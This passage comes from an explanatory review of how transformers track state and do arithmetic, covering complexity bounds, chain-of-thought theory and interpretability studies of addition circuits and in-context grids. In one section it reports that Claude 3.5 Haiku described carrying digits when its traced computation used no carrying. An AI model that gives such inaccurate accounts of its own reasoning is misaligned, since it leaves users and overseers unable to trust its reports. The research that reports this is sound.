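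They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than T. A network could meet that definition by memorising the answer to every possible input sequence, like Block's conversation machine. Such a network would have to be enormously wide, so they look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially in T.

Many machines need only a constant number of layers, however long the input. One layer is enough for the light switch: an attention head that spreads its weight evenly can count the flips, and the MLP can then compute whether the count is odd. The general result uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which splits machines into simple parts, much as whole numbers can be split into primes. For a large class called solvable machines, the only parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that an input can overwrite. The number of parts depends on the machine,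 not the input's length, and a transformer can handle each part in one layer.

Shuffles of three cups belong to this class because a solver can reduce them to two counters, one that wraps around at two and one that wraps around at three. Shuffles of five objects can't be reduced to counters this way, so Liu and colleagues could offer only the logarithmic shortcut for them.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, so the team trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 inputs. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they couldn't succeed by memorising whole sequences. For every machine, including shuffles of five objects, the best of 20 training runs was right more than 99% of the time on new sequences of the same length. More complex machines needed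 more layers, which is consistent with the theory. But training was unstable, and some runs got worse as training continued.

### How trained models track shuffled objects

The networks had fewer layers than inputs, so they must have used some shortcut, but Liu and colleagues made only a preliminary attempt to find out which. Li, Guo and Andreas studied the question in more detail in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). They trained language models, mainly a pretrained 160-million-parameter Pythia model, to give the arrangement of three or five objects after every shuffle in a sequence of 100.

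The researchers predicted what four possible algorithms would look like inside a model. A sequential model would process one more shuffle at each layer, so a probe at layer 5 could read the arrangement after five shuffles but not after fifty. In a fully parallel model, the arrangement would become readable at the same layer regardless of the number of shuffles. An associative model would combine shuffles in pairs, then in fours and eights, so a probe at each layer could read arrangements after about twice as many shuffles as at the layer before.

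The last candidate, the parity-associative algorithm, first uses parity to rule out half of the arrangements. An arrangement's parity is whether the number of swaps that produce it is even or odd, and no arrangement can be produced both ways. Swapping the two leftmost objects turns each even arrangement into a different odd one, so half of the arrangements are even and half are odd. With five objects, parity leaves 60 of the 120 arrangements. The example with cups has eight swaps, an even number, so the final order has to be A B C, B C A or C A B.

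Parity is easy for a network to compute because the order of the shuffles doesn't matter. The network only has to count the odd shuffles and check whether the total is odd. It would do this in a few early layers, then find the rest of the answer by combining longer and longer stretches of the sequence. A probe for parity would therefore succeed in early layers at all sequence lengths, while the sequence length at which a probe for the full arrangement succeeds would double with each layer.

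Li and colleagues also tested which method the models used by patching activations between two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They copied the activations for the beginning of the sequence, one layer at a time. In an associative model, information about the first shuffle moves towards the last position in steps that double in length, so changing the answer requires copying a longer stretch at deeper layers. In a parity-associative model, the parity has already reached the last position by the middle layers, so copying the earlier positions at those layers should transfer everything except the parity. These models did then give answers with the wrong parity.

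Every model that learned the task well matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and the probes and the patching always indicated the same one. None of them matched the sequential algorithm, which is not very surprising for long sequences. That algorithm needs a layer for each shuffle, and this Pythia model has 12 layers for 100 shuffles, whereas the associative algorithm needs about seven rounds. None of them learned the fully parallel algorithm either, which is more informative because one exists for three objects.

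Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the training length and much less accurate on longer ones. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did. In the parity-associative models, the parity was still correct at lengths where the full arrangement was wrong, which suggests that the parity computation generalised better than the rest of the method. Li and colleagues think these models may compute the rest with heuristics or memorised cases.

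Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and size made little difference. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text usually learned the associative algorithm, while those without pretraining usually learned the parity-associative one. When the researchers first trained the pretrained Pythia models to predict parity alone, the models learned the parity-associative algorithm instead. So a network that finds an easy partial solution early can keep it permanently as part of its method.

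Li and colleagues caution that a model could show either pattern and still work somewhat differently from the idealised algorithm. They trained their models specifically on shuffles, and they leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow a story.

### Layers are also an order

In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li summed up the finding: "Instead of following state changes step-by-step, the models organize them into hierarchies". A hierarchy still has to be built in order, from the bottom up. The network can't join shuffles 1 to 4 with shuffles 5 to 8 until an earlier layer has computed both results, so the finding doesn't show that reasoning depends on structure and not on sequence.

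The two views therefore differ on how many rounds of computation a task needs and how much the network does in each. A single forward pass has few rounds, each with a lot of parallel work, while a chain of thought can have thousands. Li suggests letting models use more layers when they answer, instead of writing more tokens, so that they can build deeper hierarchies.

### What a fixed number of layers can't do

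A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it gets no extra rounds when its input becomes longer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that circuits in a class called TC⁰ can therefore compute the result of any single forward pass. These circuits consist of simple logic gates, including majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow polynomially with the input length n, but the longest path from input to output stays the same length.

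The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the context grows at most polynomially with n, and that the network stores each number with about log n bits. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report that if each number has only a constant number of bits, a transformer falls into a weaker class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Unlimited precision would make the transformer more powerful, but researchers generally consider that unrealistic.

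Proving that a transformer can't solve a problem in one pass also requires knowing that the problem lies outside TC⁰. Tracking five shuffled objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. So Liu and colleagues' proof that no constant number of layers is enough for this task holds "unless TC⁰ = NC¹". Most experts believe the two classes differ, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes proving this as a fundamental open problem.

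Expert belief was a poor guide to some related questions in 2026. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, follows a series of posts on AI results that overturned widely held assumptions. One of those assumptions was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. None of the results settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of theoretical results from an OpenAI model compiled in October, includes no separation of the two. In November, *Applicative theories can count* (2026) still described the question as open.

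Later that month, AI systems proved a long-sought separation between two classes of algebraic formulas, VP and VNP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, so as of December 2026 the assumption has been neither proved nor refuted. If it is false, a constant-layer shortcut for five objects exists, because Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with wide enough embeddings can compute everything in TC⁰.

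They add that nobody has shown TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. However, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites lower bounds for multi-layer transformers that don't rest on unproven assumptions. These bounds depend on the number of attention heads, the embedding dimension and the precision, which together restrict how much information a layer can pass on.

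The theoretical limit on tracking objects matters less in practice than it may seem, because it applies as the input grows without bound. Even a million shuffles take only twenty rounds, and large models have dozens of layers. A model that learned to do one round in every layer or two could track five objects through any text it can read. It is harder to say whether training finds such a solution.

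*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested this with StateBench, a set of problems about tracking the values of variables. At the easiest level, a variable can't change once it is set. At the next level, a new value can replace the old one, and at the level after that, a variable can increase by some amount. At the hardest level, variables can also swap values, as the cups do. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on up to 256 changes, learned the two easiest levels but didn't completely learn the hardest, even at the lengths in their training data.

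Li and colleagues' smaller models did learn to track five objects through 100 shuffles. One likely reason for the difference is that these models were trained on the correct arrangement after every shuffle, while the StateBench models were trained on the final state. Liu and colleagues had found that transformers could fail to learn shuffles when trained on fewer of the intermediate states. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state one input at a time, were much less affected. Networks with recurrent layers also did better in the StateBench tests, handling the three easier levels perfectly with up to 64,000 changes.

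### The power that written steps add

With a chain of thought, a transformer can write the order of the cups after each shuffle, so that every forward pass has to apply only one more. Kolaitis and Sengupta report how much this helps in theory, depending on how many tokens the model writes for an input of length n:

- With about log n tokens, it still can't leave TC⁰.
- With a number proportional to n, it can compute anything that takes linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time.
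- With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tokens it writes record what the machine does at each step. To determine the symbol under the tape head, the transformer adds up the tape head's past movements to get its position. It then attends to the step when the tape head was last there and reads what the machine wrote. The two stronger results in the list use an idealised form of attention, in which each attention head attends only to the positions with the highest score.

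Weights that can do this may be very hard to learn. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) reports a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers that learn to use a chain of thought and must generalise to inputs longer than those they trained on. Under the theorem's assumptions about vocabulary and position encoding, everything they can learn this way is still in TC⁰. A chain of thought would then give transformers extra power in principle, but they could not learn to use that power at every input length.

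*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* found that in three commercial models, written steps helped with mathematics but made almost no difference on MMLU and ARC, two tests of general and scientific knowledge. It attributes this to the mathematics needing computation outside TC⁰. This uses the theory loosely, because a complexity class describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input, and a test with a fixed list of questions doesn't grow. The simpler finding that written steps help most where one result depends on another doesn't require any claim about TC⁰.

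StateBench also tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6. All did well at the two easier levels, but fell to chance at the two harder ones once the problems were between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long. The limit on a single pass can't be the whole explanation, because one of the harder levels, where variables only increase, is in TC⁰. The models could also have solved either level by writing down each new state. They may not have done so for thousands of changes in a row, or may have made a mistake along the way.

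### Whether a shortcut counts as reasoning

In *What Do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Colin Klein (2025) uses these shortcuts to argue that transformers work with language very differently from people. Klein holds that human language requires richly structured representations such as trees, while a transformer's activations support at most an ordered list. The word "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant". A person can reinterpret "fish" after reading the later words, but in most language models, later words can't affect the activations at earlier positions.

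Klein proposes that a transformer instead emulates an automaton that could have produced its training text. The transformer uses shortcuts to work out which state the automaton would be in after each word. Klein finds it surprising that a machine far smaller than a lookup table seems to be enough. On this view, a model captures the text and the permitted ways of continuing it, but not the abilities of the people who wrote it.

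Klein doesn't think this makes the achievement trivial, and compares it to convergent evolution. Hummingbirds and butterflies evolved long tongues separately because both feed from flowers. People and models may likewise produce similar text by different means.

The proposal is speculative, as Klein says, and nobody has identified such an automaton in a language model. The shuffled-objects study is also some evidence against the claim about lists. Klein accepts that a transformer could represent a tree if each later position held information about everything before it, but sees no obvious mechanism for this. In the associative models, the last position ends up with the combined effect of 100 shuffles, and attention in the later layers forms a tree-like pattern. But an arrangement of five objects is far simpler than the grammar of a sentence, so this is at most a first step towards such a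 mechanism.

A different mechanism can still be a way of reasoning. Someone who answers the light-switch question by counting flips has reasoned well, and arguably better than someone who imagines every flip. Counting works because two flips cancel out, and pairing shuffles works because shuffles are associative. Block's machine uses no such fact about the problem, since it stores each reply separately. If a network has a compact shortcut that always gives the right answer, it is hard to see why skipping some intermediate states should count against it.

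The shortcuts that networks actually learned were less reliable. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the switch problem with sequences in which each input had a 50% chance of being a flip. When they changed that proportion, accuracy fell, and it was worst for numbers of flips that had been rare in training. The network probably counts the flips correctly but has learned only case by case which counts are odd. A random sequence of 100 inputs has more than 65 flips about once in a thousand times, and 80 or more almost never, so the network had little chance to learn whether those counts are odd.

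The network's behavior looks like the failure that a statistical account predicts, because it does well on what was common in its training data and badly on what was rare. Yet the network seems to compute something relevant to the problem. In Liu and colleagues' terms, a partly learned computational shortcut can also be a statistical one. A recurrent network stayed perfectly accurate because it only has to track whether the light is on, and both states are common in training.

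The transformers also failed on sequences longer than those in training. Varying the position numbers during training only partly fixed this. Liu and colleagues then trained transformers to write out the intermediate states, with attention that favoured recent tokens. These models learned to update the state one step at a time and kept perfect accuracy on longer sequences and on unusual numbers of flips.

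## How models add numbers: one algorithm or many rules

The transformers that tracked a light switch probably counted the flips correctly but learned only case by case which counts were odd. Language models seem to add numbers similarly, by combining many rules that each determine part of the answer. Researchers disagree about whether such a collection of rules is computation or elaborate pattern matching. Addition is the best-studied case because researchers know the answer to every problem and can test a proposed mechanism on thousands of sums.

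### Addition on a clock face

The clearest example of a single algorithm comes from a small network that adds modulo 113, which Beckmann and Queloz use to illustrate principled understanding. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained this one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped only long after it had memorised the training sums, a delayed improvement called "grokking".

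The network learned to add numbers as angles, like hours on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Adding the angles gives 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90 degrees. The hour at 90 degrees is 3, which matches 7 + 8 = 15, since 15 is 3 more than 12.

The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Its attention and MLP layers then combine two such points using the standard formulas for adding angles:

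cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 210 and 240 degrees, the first formula gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Those are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees.

In the last step, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. On the clock, the correct answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the correct answer's neighbours are only about 3 degrees away and score more than 0.998, so a small error could change the answer. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. On a second clock where each hour is 150 degrees, 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the scores from both clocks are added, 3 gets 2 and no other hour gets more than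 1.

For inputs a and b, the logit for an answer c is then approximately

Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113

where each k is the speed of one circle and αₖ is its weight. This network used five speeds: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found that this formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the five speeds from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the method to multiplication, which becomes addition if the network represents each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

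Nanda and colleagues' network only memorised for the first 1,400 passes through its examples. Over the next 8,000, the circuit formed and contributed increasingly to its answers on the training sums, but accuracy on new sums stayed low. It jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, because the circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty didn't grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

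After 9,000 passes, most of a general algorithm was already in this network's weights, but someone who tested it then would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples.

### The bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text alongside everything else, so their solution may be less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of them do arithmetic, mainly Llama3-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token.

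Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. The model still gave correct answers when the researchers kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their average activations.

To find out what these neurons respond to, the researchers recorded their activations across pairs of numbers up to 300. Many neurons followed a simple rule. One was most active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other rules depended on a remainder (such as whether a number is even), a pattern of digits, or whether the two inputs were equal.

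For each rule, the researchers listed all the problems it covers, then made an equally long list of the problems on which a given neuron was most active or contributed most to the answer. If the two lists shared at least 60% of their problems, they counted the neuron as following the rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons they examined for each operation followed at least one rule.

No single rule is enough to produce an answer. For 226 − 68, each neuron whose rule applies slightly raises the logit for 158, usually along with the logits for other numbers. The model outputs 158 because the combined increase is largest for that number.

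Nikankin and colleagues tested this by disabling all the neurons that followed a particular rule. On problems the rule covered, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. For individual problems, disabling neurons from several rules that applied reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, disabling 25 neurons per layer from applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. They found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules had replaced, unlike in the network that grokked.

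"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that language models do arithmetic using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics". Other researchers have described a network that plays Othello in similar terms.

The same neurons also work for arithmetic problems written in different ways. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. Llama-3-8B sometimes solved a problem in words or code but failed when it was written in symbols. Copying the activations of about 50 of these neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

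This repair changes neurons in the layers that produce the answer, so the copied activations may already contain the answer. The experiment shows that the same neurons can determine the answer in each format, but not that the failed run first went wrong in those neurons.

### Trigonometry in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion after studying two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a close relative of Llama3-8B. They found that the models represent numbers on a shape like a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. For a number a, its coordinates are

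a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The period T of a circle is how far one has to count to return to the same position. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share a position, so the circle represents the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

To test whether the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then patched in activations for the original number. In GPT-J, the real activations raised the logit for the original answer by up to 8.34. Activations reconstructed from the nine helix coordinates alone raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. So the helix captures most of the information about the first number that GPT-J uses.

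They then traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model combines the two helices into the third using the formulas for adding angles, as on the clock face, but they couldn't isolate that step. They also say that a model may use this trigonometric method together with others.

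*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes these as two camps, one finding algorithms and the other heuristics, and tries to connect them by tracing Llama-3-8B's computation through its layers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, offer a more detailed reconciliation, based on 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling these neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in that MLP reduced accuracy only to 86%.

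The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the model is asked what time it will be some hours from now, one neuron with period 5 multiplies two signals. One signal is strong when the current hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. This resembles one of the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues describe, but each neuron in the group also pushes the activations in its own direction on the circle with period 5. Together, the pushes point to the remainder when the sum is divided by five. For 18 + 4, the group with period 5 points to 2, the one with period 2 to "even" and the one with period 10 to a last digit of 2.

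So a neuron can follow a partial rule while its group performs trigonometric addition, which may also explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons one at a time, and a neuron whose activation rises and falls smoothly every ten numbers could pass their 60% test and be counted as following a rule about last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the overall shape of the representation, where individual neurons are hard to see.

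The model uses the same neurons to count months. Asked which month is six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching activations from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, which made the model answer "February". Patching activations from the August question into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. All six periods divide 100, so these groups of neurons can't distinguish 14 from 114.

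When the model named the wrong month, it had often added correctly and then made an error converting the sum to a month. Patching recovered the right sum, such as 30 for "What month is twenty months after October?", in 63% of attempts on questions the model had got wrong.

Trigonometry explains addition better than it explains arithmetic in general, and it may not cover everything that models do with numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied addition in a single model, and they had to set the signals to ten times their normal size to steer its answers along the circles. A rule that responds to two equal inputs has no obvious place in a trigonometric method. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, the helix captured less than a generic summary of the activations did when GPT-J divided by 5 or multiplied by 1.5.

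### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds one sum, 36 + 59, and found that it computes the size of the answer and its last digit at the same time.

To estimate the size of the sum, the model uses features for a number near 57, which activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature activates another for a sum near 92. To find the last digit, the model uses features for a number ending in 9, which activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That feature activates another for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95.

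Together, these two results determine the sum. Among the numbers within 4 of 92, only 95 ends in 5. In general, an exact last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 leave only one possible answer. The model doesn't have to carry, because the estimate already includes the effect of the carry.

Anthropic researchers tested this by suppressing features while the model added two numbers ending in 6 and 9. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. The separation wasn't perfect, because suppressing the features for the 9 produced 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

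The model answered "95" when told to reply in one word. Lindsey and colleagues then asked how it had got that, and it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the attribution graph for the one-word answer contained the same features as before, with no carrying, so the model's explanation is not evidence of how it did the sum. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process.

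The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active as the model predicted that one measurement would end at minute 45. That measurement began at minute 6, and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal has published one volume a year since 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

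Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate result. When the input is "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also feed into other features that lead to 27. Features that respond to the type of expression favour the path to 27. Lindsey and colleagues base this account on an attribution graph, so it is more tentative than their finding from the journal experiment.

### Storing sums and storing parts of sums

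Claude looks up 6 + 9 in something like a memorised table. Most people also learn the sums of single digits by heart and use them to add longer numbers. Whether the lookup counts as memorising the answer depends on what the table contains.

A model that stored the sum of every ordered pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries, and it could not add a pair whose entry was missing. A table that gives only the last digit of the sum needs 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits. The entry for 6 and 9 applies to 100 of the 10,000 pairs, including 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and 86 + 9. A model could learn this entry from some of those pairs and use it for the rest.

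The estimate needs a table too, but a coarse one is enough. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 99 fall into 20 bands of five, such as 35 to 39 and 55 to 59. Two numbers from those bands add up to between 90 and 98, so an estimate of 94 is never off by more than 4. A table of 400 entries for pairs of bands and one of 100 entries for pairs of last digits are enough to give all 10,000 sums exactly, using 500 entries in total. Claude's features don't divide the numbers this neatly, but the example shows how two tables of partial results can replace a much larger table of answers.

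The saving grows with the size of the numbers. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, but still only 100 pairs of last digits. Block's conversation machine saves nothing this way, because each entry applies to only one conversation.

### Whether combined rules are an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a genuine algorithm, which in theory would get every problem right. But some exact algorithms consist of partial rules. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers meet the first condition (3, 10, 17 and so on) and seven meet the second (10, 23, 36 and so on). Only 10 meets both, and the order in which the conditions are applied makes no difference. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that any such pair of remainders identifies exactly one number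 in this range, because 7 and 13 share no factor and 7 × 13 = 91.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that small networks use an approximate form of this method. Earlier researchers had found that some networks add angles, as on the clock face, while others average the two points on the circle, and had treated these as different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues found that in both kinds of network, each neuron in the first layer is active for a set of candidate answers that includes the right one. The sets differ between groups of neurons, and their overlap picks out the answer. The number of different speeds a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

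Their proof assumes that neurons respond in smooth waves, as they did in their trained networks. Whether neurons in language models do the same remains unproven, although the groups that Feucht and colleagues found work in much the same way. The proof does show that finding a partial rule in every neuron is no evidence against an algorithm. The rules must together single out the right answer across the whole range of problems, and classifying neurons individually can't show whether they do.

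A model's errors give some evidence of whether it uses one algorithm or many rules. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. If it failed because it lacked rules for some problems, fewer neurons should have applied to those problems. On average, more neurons applied, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. That looks more like a general method carried out imprecisely than gaps in a set of stored cases, though the difference was small.

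Even the network that grokked has an algorithm that is exact only within a limited range. It has learned a position on each circle for the numbers from 0 to 112 and no others. The method children learn at school is more general, because it goes digit by digit and so works for numbers of any length. Most of the evidence from language models concerns numbers that fit into one token, and models that split numbers into digits must need further steps to combine them.

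*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B is general and reliable enough to justify trusting the model on untested sums, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the output. That condition often fails. For example, Llama-3.1-8B can add months correctly and still name the wrong month. In Naganna and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right when they were written as code, but only 75% when written in symbols and 65% when written as word problems, even though the three formats share neurons.

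The rule "ends in 6, ends in 9, so the sum ends in 5" is a pattern based on a surface feature, the last digit, but it holds for every pair of whole numbers with those endings. The shortcut that Lin and colleagues found, stringing numbers together and ignoring the variables, is also a pattern, but it fails when a step subtracts a variable. Calling both "pattern matching" does not distinguish a rule that will work on a new problem from one that may not.

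## Structure that a network contains but may not use

Language models represent numbers on circles and use those circles to add. But finding an arrangement that mirrors a problem is easier than showing that the model uses it. The arrangement could be a side effect of a simpler method. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether Llama-3.1-8B uses a hidden grid of words or produces it only as a side effect.

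### A hidden grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed sixteen common words at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They generated a random walk, which moves at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour and produces a list such as "apple bird milk sand sun". The model was given only the list and predicted the next word. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to neighbours of the current word. A word has three neighbours on average, so spreading the probability evenly over all sixteen words would score about 19%. The model reached about 90% after a thousand words.

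The researchers also averaged the model's activations for each word over its recent occurrences. They plotted the sixteen averages using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The plot showed no grid early in the list, but later in the list the averages from the deeper layers formed the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. When the words came from a ring or a honeycomb instead, the averages formed that shape.

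To measure this, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy of the representations:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The researchers concluded that the model first reorganises its representations and then uses them to predict.

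The researchers considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies whatever followed the current word earlier in the list. With n words, the chance that a given word has already appeared in a list of length l is about 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l. For a grid of 25 words, this chance is 98% after 100 words. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly and then more steeply, so they rejected this explanation. But the calculation assumes that the model copies perfectly after one example, and a real network may copy weakly until it has seen several.

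The timing is only a correlation, but Park and colleagues also intervened by shifting the activations of the last word, within the plane of the plot, to the position of a different word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the shift. Using three principal components instead of two raised this to 68%. Park and colleagues describe the causal link as strong but incomplete.

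In another of their experiments, the model did not follow the most prominent structure in its activations. The days of the week already lie on a circle there, in calendar order. The researchers put the days on a new ring in a shuffled order and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. The first two principal components still showed the calendar order, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model predicted according to the new ring, although a plot of only the first two components would have suggested that it followed the calendar.

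### Drawing the grid by averaging

A year later, Arditi (2026) proposed in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model doesn't need the grid because an induction circuit would be enough. The circuit's previous-token heads and induction heads together retrieve whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current word. In a random walk, any word that followed "apple" before must be its neighbour, so the circuit's predictions are always valid.

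The same circuit could produce the grid by accident. A previous-token head mixes each word's representation with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Over many occurrences, the average for a word therefore contains the word itself plus an average of its neighbours. Arditi modelled this with one step of mixing:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σ eⱼ, summed over the neighbours j in N(i)

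Here eᵢ is the starting vector for word i and |N(i)| is the number of its neighbours. Suppose the starting vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so that any two have an overlap (dot product) of 0. Number the words from left to right and top to bottom. Word 1, in the corner, has words 2 and 5 as neighbours, while word 2 has words 1, 3 and 6:

ẽ₁ = e₁ + ½e₂ + ½e₅

ẽ₂ = e₂ + ⅓e₁ + ⅓e₃ + ⅓e₆

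The two now share ⅓ of e₁ and ½ of e₂, so their overlap is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. Words 1 and 3 aren't neighbours, but both neighbour word 2, so their overlap is ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. Words that are not neighbours and have no neighbour in common still have an overlap of 0. Mixing has made words more similar the closer they are on the grid, although the calculation didn't use their coordinates.

PCA turns these similarities into a plot. Adding the average of a word's neighbours strengthens differences that change gradually across the grid, such as left versus right, and cancels differences that alternate from one word to the next. The two strongest gradual differences are left to right and top to bottom, so PCA uses them as the axes of the plot. Arditi started with random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, whose plot showed no structure. After a single step of mixing, the plot showed a clear grid.

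A trace of this mixing also appears in the model itself. When Arditi plotted individual occurrences instead of averages, the activations for "math" depended on the word before it. When "math" followed "plane", they tended to lie between the average positions of "plane" and "math". If each word simply had a place on an internal map, its position should not depend on the word before it.

### Removing heads and removing the grid

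The calculation shows that mixing can produce a grid, but not that the model gets its answers without using one. To check this, Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads on a separate test, then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero.

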